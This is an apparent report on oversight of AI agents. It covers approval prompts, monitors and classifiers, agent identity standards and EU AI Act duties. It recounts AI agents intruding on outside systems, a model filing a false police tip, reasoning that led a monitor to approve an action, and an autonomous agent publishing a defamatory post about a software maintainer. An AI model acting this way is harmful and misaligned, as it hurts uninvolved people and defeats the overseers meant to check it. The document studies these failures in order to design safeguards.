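The operator can first intervene before the run, when it decides what the agent can do. An instruction is the weakest kind of limit, because it works only if its author thought of the case and the model obeys. A technical limit works whether or not the model obeys. Most web forms send their contents in a type of message called a POST request, while opening a page uses a GET request. A filter that blocked POST requests would probably have stopped the tip. It would also have blocked log-ins and many harmless forms, and it would not have prevented changes on websites that accept them through GET.

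An agent can also be required to get approval before each action, by showing a person what it intends to do and waiting for an answer. A reviewer who saw the tip's text beside the address of a police website would have refused it within seconds. But this was an automated test that visited random pages, so there was nobody to ask, and hiring someone to approve every click would have defeated the purpose of automating it.

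A monitor can make the decision instead. After the intrusions, Anthropic deployed a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspect. It flags unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent can't continue while the person takes time to respond. The classifier might not have flagged the police tip, since the test allowed internet access and the model was not trying to escape. Rijo reports that Anthropic's newer tooling blocked every case in the October report, but the company already knew about those cases.

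With interruption, by contrast, the agent keeps going until someone watching stops it. This would hardly have helped in Philadelphia, because only moments separate filling in a form from submitting it. Interruption suits long runs much better. According to Anthropic, the seven runs behind its four intrusions each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time for a person to notice something wrong. Watching is not enough, though. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the run continue.

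The last resort is to reverse the action. If Anthropic had found the tip on the day of the run, it could have asked the police to delete it before anyone read it. In this case, a spam filter that Anthropic did not control had already caught the tip. But some harm can't be reversed. If a detective had spent a week looking for the witness, that time would have been lost. Similarly, deleting a stolen copy of a file doesn't erase what the thief learned from it. An operator also can't reverse an action it doesn't know about, so the value of this safeguard depends on how quickly someone reads the transcripts.

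### How people answer permission prompts

Coding agents provide the best evidence on approval in practice, because they ask for it constantly. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks its user before it runs most commands or changes a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and should be approved, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring carelessness would require the acceptance rate for harmful requests alone. But a user who approves about thirteen prompts for each one they reject has little reason to read the next one closely.

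Many users stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

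Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and for an expert it may be the better use of attention. However, the figures count interruptions, not the harmful actions those interruptions prevented. Users who have switched off the prompts can also object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people watched no more carefully than before.

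Research on other kinds of review suggests that people often miss the errors that matter. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

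The effort of rejecting a suggestion also affects how people review it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Refusing a permission prompt likewise takes more effort than accepting it, because accepting takes one keystroke while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead.

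People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. None of these experiments involved an AI agent asking for permission, so their error rates will not carry over exactly. But an agent's harmful actions are usually much rarer than one in a hundred, and they come with the agent's suggestion that they are fine.

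### What one reviewer can check in an hour

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer may not have time to check every action. Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. A reviewer who spends t seconds on each action can check 3,600 / t actions an hour.

| Time spent on each action | Actions checked in an hour | Share of the agent's 360 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | 100%, with half the hour left over |
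| 30 seconds | 120 | 33% |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 6 | under 2% |

Five seconds is long enough to read a short command, but not for the bookkeeper in the invoice example to open the accounts and notice that the agent created the matching order moments earlier. That check might take two minutes, in which case the firm would need twelve reviewers to keep up with one agent.

If the agent waits for each answer, the reviewer sees every action before it runs, but the work takes much longer. An hour of agent work takes four hours if the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action, and thirteen if the reviewer spends two minutes. An employee with a deadline can save time only by reading faster or switching the prompts off. At 30 seconds each, reading the roughly 17,600 recorded actions from the attack on Hugging Face would take about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks, while the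 attack itself took only a few days.

Reviewers can keep up much more easily if agents need approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agent above would ask for approval about three times an hour. A reviewer could spend five minutes on each request and still oversee four agents at once.

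The hard part is then deciding which actions belong in the 0.8%. Submitting a form is routine on a shopping site and serious on a police site, but both may appear in the agent's software as the same kind of request. A programmer writing rules to sort the actions, or another model reading each request, can make the mistake that the reviewer would have caught.

Claude Code's auto mode does this kind of sorting with a classifier, which replaces most of the prompts. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't lead it to approve an action, as Mythos 5's reasoning had in effect led Anthropic's offline monitor to do. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or between one and two an hour for the agent in the example. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped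 its instructions. That miss rate is worrying if the alternative is a careful person with plenty of time, but it is a clear improvement for a user who would otherwise have turned the prompts off.

### An agent that could not stop

Human oversight also depends on the agent being able to call for help or give up. That option failed in the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which repeatedly tried to abandon its unreachable target before attacking outside systems. SecurityWeek reports that the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget. No one had approved the model's actions, monitored them or intervened before it reached that preset limit.

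The failed command does not excuse what followed, because the model could have written that it was stuck and stopped. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's later review found that 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, while 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. The model never raised the question of whether it had permission and, unlike Mythos 5, never wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three.

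Still, an agent's repeated failed attempts to quit are an unusually clear warning to its operator. They almost never occur in harmless runs, so an alert for them would produce few false alarms, and nobody would have to judge what the model believed. It would also help to put the exit outside the machine the agent is working on, so that an agent that breaks its own test environment can still leave it. In Anthropic's reruns of another intrusion, the research model abandoned its impossible task every time the instructions allowed it to do so without penalty, which suggests that agents would use such an exit.

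A person is still needed even when the exit works, because an agent that is confident in a bad plan has no reason to use it. Haiku 4.5 would have had no reason to use one in Philadelphia, where the task was going well from its point of view.

### Who takes the blame for an approved action

Approval also establishes who authorised what. If the invoice agent had asked the bookkeeper to approve the $4,000 payment, the firm would have a record with a name, a time and an amount, and an investigator would know whom to question first. Knowing this, the bookkeeper might read the request more carefully. Many firms already require a second person's signature on large or irreversible payments for the same reasons, and using an agent gives them no reason to stop.

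But a name on a record can also mislead. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

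One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand. They made serious errors. They also had little practice flying manually at high altitude, largely because the autopilot normally did it. Elish argues that public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid too little attention to the automation that had made those mistakes more likely.

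A later case more closely resembles supervising an AI agent. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency but did not design the system to warn the driver. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

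Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez, the driver, had been looking at a phone, and named this as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A fair inquiry would need an account from both the driver and the company, but the court case penalised only the driver.

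The bookkeeper could end up in a similar position. Suppose the approval screen showed the supplier's name, the amount and the words "matching order found", and the bookkeeper had forty such screens to clear before lunch. The record would show that the bookkeeper had authorised a fraudulent payment, but not that the screen had left out the time the agent created the order, or that the firm had allowed ten seconds for each decision. The manager who set the pace and the developer who designed the screen could both use that record to blame the bookkeeper.

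Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a similar objection to the rules themselves. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight of certain systems. Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms in some form and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. In Green's view, such policies make matters worse because they lend legitimacy to flawed systems and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

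Airports already do something like this by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag and recording whether the screener notices. A firm could likewise plant a few invoices with freshly forged orders among the requests its bookkeeper sees. If the bookkeeper stops nine out of ten, approval is a real safeguard, and it is reasonable to ask why the tenth got through. But if only one is stopped, the firm knows that its safeguard doesn't work and will find it hard to blame an employee for the next loss. The approval record would be more useful to an investigator if it also stored what the reviewer saw, how long they had and how many other requests they handled that hour.

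These objections are much stronger against requiring approval for every action than against requiring it for a few consequential ones, when the reviewer has the time and information to refuse. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had trained the model, written its instructions and run the test, and no contractor had clicked "approve" on the tip. The lack of a reviewer made the false report possible, but it also left Anthropic with no one else to blame when the police complained.

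## The anonymous agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the software library matplotlib. The Philadelphia police found out whose agent had written to them, but Shambaugh heard from the person behind his attacker only anonymously. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the account name crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where many programmers share and review code. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers and leave it to work by itself.

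### The rejected code and the blog post

Matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February, Shambaugh rejected the agent's proposed change to the code. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the change as a minor potential speed improvement, which the agent submitted in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take part in any contribution, and its maintainers reserve "Good first issue" tasks for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up this task than he would have spent making the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

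The agent answered with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had gone through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and presented invented details as fact. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and of rejecting the code because he felt threatened by AI, writing, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent apologised on 11 February, but it kept submitting code to other projects.

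About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post but not to his reply or the full discussion. This is one person's informal count, but it suggests the post could have done real damage to someone less able to respond. Shambaugh already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had time to publish a reply within a day or so.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica admitted this and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. He had no comparable way to put pressure on whoever was running the agent.

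### What Shambaugh learned about the operator

GitHub's rule for machine accounts made someone responsible for the agent's actions but gave Shambaugh no way to reach that person. In The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), a GitHub spokesperson said that people may set up a "machine account" with a valid email address if they accept responsibility for what it does. GitHub did not specify whether the account holder must have a working public address or reply to complaints. The Register wrote to the Gmail address linked to the agent's account and had received no answer by the time it published.

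Shambaugh's first evidence came from the account's public activity on GitHub, which a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract after he asked for help. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, so Shambaugh took this as good evidence that software was running without constant direction. But the timing didn't show what instructions the software had.

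He also published a way for the operator to come forward anonymously. The operator would send him a unique string of characters and then post the same string from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the sender controlled the account, but not that the sender's version of events was true.

Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the operator. By that person's account, which Shambaugh published, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to keep a blog about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that their only response to complaints about the attack was to tell the agent "you should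 act more professional".

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God!" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

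OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, so the operator may not have written all of it. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. A history of the edits would have shown whether the operator had made the agent combative or had failed to notice the agent making itself combative, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. These personal estimates depend partly on a statement from the operator, who had reasons to play down their own role.

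No single AI company could have settled the question either, because the operator had switched between models from several providers and no provider saw everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the person who deployed the agent and the underlying model as unknown.

Shambaugh's remedies were mostly informal. He published his own version of events, asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The account then went inactive. The Register reported that someone had removed the blog post but could not establish who, while Shambaugh later wrote that the post had stayed up after the apology. He also found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt.

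American courts can order a website to identify an anonymous user who is being sued for defamation. Shambaugh's posts do not mention a lawsuit, and the cost of one would deter many volunteers. A court order might also have revealed little, since GitHub may have held only an email address and some connection records.

### Three kinds of record

Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent, because it identified itself as one, and he knew which account it used. He still needed a link from that account to a person or organisation, a way to contact them that they could not ignore, and records to check their answer against. He also needed someone who could stop the agent in the meantime. GitHub could have suspended the account, but Shambaugh points out that no central company can shut down OpenClaw agents, because the software is on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

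Two years earlier, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assessed three measures that would supply much of this. The paper focuses on cases where a company provides either the whole agent or its underlying model as a service, and calls that company the deployer. All of an agent's inputs and outputs pass through the deployer's systems, so the deployer can label, monitor or store them.

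An agent identifier is a label attached to some of an agent's outputs. It may indicate only that an AI agent is involved, or identify a particular agent. Chan and colleagues propose also attaching an "agent card", which could cover the underlying model and its test results, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who heard that an agent was running a financial scam could match the identifier on the payments to the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

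Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and does not have to store them, which suits customers who want their data kept private. Because the monitor has to decide at once, real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on releasing personal information. A rule that an agent may not publish anything about a named private person without approval would have covered the attack on Shambaugh. Deployers can also monitor groups of agents, since some harm, such as price-fixing, is visible only by comparing the behaviour of several agents.

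Activity logs store an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues want both the deployer and the websites or tools that an agent uses to keep them, because the deployer can record how the agent behaved overall and a website can record what the agent did there. Logs may also record changes to the agent itself, including edits to a file like SOUL.md.

| Measure | Who would hold the record | What existed in Shambaugh's case |
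|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The body that issues it, with a copy at each website the agent uses | An account name and an email address |
| Real-time monitoring | The deployer, or the website, which may keep only its warnings | Possibly some checks by the model providers, each of which saw part of the agent's work |
| Activity logs | The deployer for the whole run, and each website for its own part | GitHub's public record, and whatever the operator had kept |

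Chan and colleagues recognised that many users would run agents themselves, as this operator did. Those users decide where the logs are kept. Companies that rent out computing power could ask large customers to prove that they have measures such as logging in place, but a single agent writing blog posts uses far too little computing power for them to notice. Websites have more leverage over small operators, because almost every useful agent needs access to somebody else's service. GitHub, for example, could block an agent from posting until its operator supplies a verified contact.

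### How an identifier could work

Before an agent goes online, the issuer of a useful identifier confirms that the agent's operator exists and can be reached, for example by checking a company's registration or a person's identity document. Chan and colleagues suggest independent certifiers, similar to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. The issuer then creates a short digital document that lists the agent's number, the issuer, the company that runs the agent, an address for complaints and an expiry date. The issuer can include the operator's name in the document or keep it in a private file.

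The issuer signs the document using a secret key, which is a long number that only the issuer knows. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the issuer signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. Another agent could still copy the document and present it as its own, so the original agent needs a secret key too. It signs each request, along with the time, and the website checks the signature against the agent's public key in the document.

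The agent also needs proof of what its operator has allowed it to do. This is usually provided through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. The person logs in and approves certain permissions, and the agent receives a token, a piece of data that it sends to the website with each request. SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, recommended in comments to the US government that permissions be signed so that any system can check them independently. It also proposed that an agent needing more authority send a request that a human or another authorised agent can understand without further context.

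Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Token exchange, a 2020 extension of OAuth, covers this case. The first agent trades its token for a new one, which names the person who gave the original permission and the agent now acting for them. The token can also list earlier agents, nested one inside another. Under the standard, a website must consider only the person and the current agent when it decides whether to grant access. The earlier agents are listed only as information for someone who later has to find out what happened.

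An issuer can easily revoke an identifier by adding it to a public list of cancelled ones, but this works only if websites check the list. Making credentials expire quickly is more robust, because the agent has to keep renewing them and the issuer can refuse. If a credential lasts an hour and its owner cancels it after ten minutes, a website that does not check the list will accept the agent for another fifty minutes. In that time, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 300 more actions.

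### One purchase through two agents

Suppose the bookkeeper from the invoice example asks the firm's office agent to buy a printer for no more than $400 by Friday. The office agent gives the job to a shopping agent that a separate company runs. Both agents already have identifiers, and the purchase leaves a record at each step.

| Step | What the record states | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper authorises the office agent | One printer, up to $400, until Friday | The firm |
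| The office agent authorises the shopping agent | One printer, up to $350, for one hour, on behalf of the bookkeeper | The firm and the shopping company |
| The shopping agent places the order | One printer for $340, signed with the agent's own key | The shopping company and the shop |
| The shop accepts the order | The checks it made, their results and the time | The shop |

Before accepting the order, the shop confirms that an issuer it trusts signed the shopping agent's identifier, that the identifier is still valid and that the agent signed this order. It also checks that the price is within the agent's limit. The bookkeeper would have allowed an order for $380, but the shop would reject it because the office agent passed on permission for only $350.

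In general, an agent must not be able to pass on more authority than it has, but applying this rule to each permission separately doesn't limit the total. If the office agent let two shopping agents spend $350 each, both permissions would be within the $400 limit, but together the agents could spend $700. To prevent this, someone, such as the firm's bank, must keep a running total for the whole task.

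Suppose the shopping agent got the $340 price by claiming that the firm was a charity. Every check in the table would still have succeeded, because an agent with a valid identifier can still lie. But when the shop discovers the lie, it knows which company ran the agent and where to send its complaint. The shopping company's logs should show whether its agent made up the claim or repeated what the office agent had told it. If the claim came from the office agent, the same logs lead to the firm, whose own logs should show whether the bookkeeper was involved.

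Without these records, the shop would have only an order from an unfamiliar account, just as Shambaugh had only a blog post from one. Even with them, the shop would depend on two companies having kept honest logs and agreeing to share them. But it could start the inquiry itself, whereas Hugging Face could not compare records with OpenAI until OpenAI made contact. An agent using a stolen account, as OpenAI's did, would still appear under someone else's identifier.

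### Agent identity standards in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that many companies follow, began work on this problem in February. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) drafted a plan for a demonstration project using commercially available products. The plan received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for logging in, told NIST that a gap exists between what people expect of agent identity and what developers have built.

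After reading the comments, NIST observed that many of the problems had "plagued identity management systems for decades". In the Hugging Face attack, for instance, many of OpenAI's test runs had shared one credential, an old mistake that has nothing to do with AI. The newer problem is delegation. WorkOS, another identity company, notes that NIST considers it an open question how authority should pass from one agent to a second and then a third.

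In October, Booth and colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post on how such systems should be designed. The project itself is still at an early stage. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre in charge, still listed it as "Soliciting Comments" in November, with a draft project description yet to come. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the centre now uses where its February paper had "AI".)

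Even if NIST finishes the project, it might not help someone in Shambaugh's position. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the February paper, says that NIST plans to study agents inside businesses and does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. Starting there is sensible, because a business can give an identity to every agent it runs. But the business already knows who is responsible for those agents, unlike a stranger who encounters one.

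The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, is among the standards NIST is considering. In the November 2025 version, the software running an agent sends its name and version number when it connects to a tool, but the protocol does not verify them. A tool can also require a login through OAuth, which ties the agent's requests to a user account that approved them. The protocol does not require the software to report which model is running, who the operator is or whether another agent passed on the task, and it does not require either side to keep a log. It would have recorded nothing about the attack on Shambaugh, because that agent used GitHub's command-line program.

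It is hard to measure how often agents disclose what they are, because a website can count the agents that identify themselves but not the ones that pass as people. Chan and colleagues give no rate. People also pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that such people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The matplotlib case also shows why an operator might prefer an agent not to disclose that it is an AI. The agent did disclose this, and the maintainers rejected its code under a rule against unsupervised AI contributions. They had good reasons for the rule, but it gives other operators a motive to let their agents pose as human beginners. Operators are more likely to keep disclosing if it brings some benefit, such as faster access or a higher limit on requests, so that honest operators are not worse off than dishonest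 ones.

### Objections to identifying agents

Shambaugh wants laws that require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to an owner, make operators liable for what their agents do, and make platforms enforce these rules. Such laws could reduce people's privacy. As agents take over more of what people do online, records of an agent's activity reveal more of its user's life. Someone might use an agent to research an illness or publish criticism of an employer under a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues warn that governments and deployers could abuse these records for surveillance, which would be easier than watching people directly because so much of the activity passes through a few companies.

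The usual reply is that operators can be reachable without being publicly named. A website would see only the agent's number, as other drivers see only a car's number plate, and the issuer would forward complaints to the operator. Chan and colleagues would release identifying details only to someone who shows a compelling need, possibly with an independent adjudicator's approval. This would have given Shambaugh most of what he first asked for. He had offered the operator anonymity because he mainly wanted to know which model the agent used and what was in its SOUL.md. Forwarding a message could have taken minutes instead of six days, and a court could still have obtained the name if he had decided to sue.

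This reply does not remove the risk, because the issuer would hold a list of who runs which agents, and both hackers and governments would want that list. Giving each agent a different number on every website would make it harder for websites to combine their records, but also harder to notice one agent harassing people on several of them. Which danger is greater probably depends on what the agent is doing, so it seems reasonable to demand stronger identification for moving money than for reading web pages.

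Another objection is that identifiers would give a few companies the power to decide who may run an agent. If banks and major websites accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if the deployers logged too much or served some users badly. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data. They suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for high-risk services. The law could consider an operator's use of identifiers when deciding liability, instead of having websites turn unidentified agents away.

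They also point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free certificates to websites, as a model for an issuer that no large company controls. But Let's Encrypt can do this cheaply because it checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. An agent identifier issued in the same way would give the agent a lasting name that nobody could forge. This would help websites block repeat offenders, but victims could not use it to find the person responsible. Checking real identities costs more and excludes people without the right documents, so there is some conflict between keeping the system open and making it fully accountable.

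The hardest problem is that some operators will ignore the scheme. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it at home and leave out the identifier. Websites could turn away agents without one, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can use a website the way a person does, and might present forged or stolen identity documents. Tests that tell people from machines also become less reliable as machines improve. A website that wanted to exclude every unidentified agent might therefore end up asking its human visitors to prove who they are, and even people who have never used an agent would lose their anonymity.

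This is a good reason not to expect identifiers to stop determined attackers, but a weaker reason not to have them at all. The person who ran MJ Rathbun said they had been careless, not malicious, and had given the agent accounts under its own name. An operator like that might well have registered the agent if GitHub had required it, and might have supervised it more closely knowing that complaints would reach them. The police would still have to deal with malicious operators, as they do when no AI is involved.

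Some agents may have no operator. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that holding companies liable does not cover agents with no owner, and calls for an AI credit system. An identifier would be of little use in a lawsuit over such an agent because it would not lead to anyone. It could still limit the damage if a responsible person had to renew it regularly. If the owner died or disappeared, the identifier would expire, and websites that required a valid one would stop accepting the agent.

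## The European Union's rules on logs, oversight and incident reports

An identifier can lead an injured party to the company behind an agent, but it does not require that company to keep records or explain them. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, creates such duties for some AI systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, days before they would have taken effect.

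### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds. The first is a system that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside assessment of that product. The second is a system intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, border control and access to essential services. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the invoice agent would not be high-risk.

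The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under their own authority. (Chan and colleagues used "deployer" for the company that supplies an agent as a service, which is usually the provider under the Act.) The definition of a deployer, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. This exclusion may well apply to the person who ran MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment".

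### Logs and human oversight

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public square. These include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late, which is one of the EU's reasons for the postponement.

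Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers for logs "under their control" (text as reproduced by activeMind.legal). If the provider runs the system as an online service, the deployer may control very few logs.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26, as quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

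These rules address several reasons human approval often fails, but they set no minimum review time and no test of whether reviewers catch errors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

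### Reporting serious incidents

If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the rules in the country where the incident happened. A deployer that discovers an incident must inform the provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* shows that a deployer that cannot reach the provider has to make the report itself.

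Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and most agents run on one. The Act classes the most advanced as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations falls into this class. Autonomy and the ability to use tools can also count towards the classification. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines for these reports.

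| Result of the incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

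These are maximum periods, and they start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If the Code covers a research model still in testing, its five days for the Hugging Face attack would have started around 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. For Claude's January intrusion, no deadline would have started for about seven months, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed it. A company that never reads its transcripts could therefore stay within every deadline. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them.

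According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must also investigate the incident, assess the risk, correct the problem and cooperate with the authorities. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A repair can easily destroy evidence, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in July and cleared the agents' message board, although that service was not a high-risk AI system.

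The Code has less legal force than the Act. In the Omnibus, the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied. To show compliance, providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. A company that refuses to sign must still obey Article 55 and show in another way that it does.

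### What applies in late 2026

The Omnibus changed the dates for high-risk systems and left those for general-purpose models alone.

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models, including incident reports for the most capable | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
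| Logs, human oversight and deployers' duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The start date for incident reporting is less clear. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 73, which covers incident reports, is in the ninth chapter, which kept its original date. Artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates.

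The central bank is probably right in practice. The rules the EU postponed include those for classifying a system as high-risk. Under the revised Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new start date. So until December 2027, there seems to be no high-risk system whose provider would have to report an incident under Article 73.

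Article 111 also creates a lasting exemption. A recruitment system that a company first sells on 1 December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly, and so can later copies of the same system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption could be short for agents, because developers often replace the underlying model, but the Omnibus does not specify whether doing so counts as a significant design change.

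Enforcement of the duties already in force began on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement depends in practice on each member state having set up its authority. The AI Office supervises a system itself when the same company, or group of companies, made both the system and its underlying model, with some exceptions. In those cases, it can order the company to explain the system, give access to it and preserve data. It can also enter offices in the EU, question staff and impose fines.

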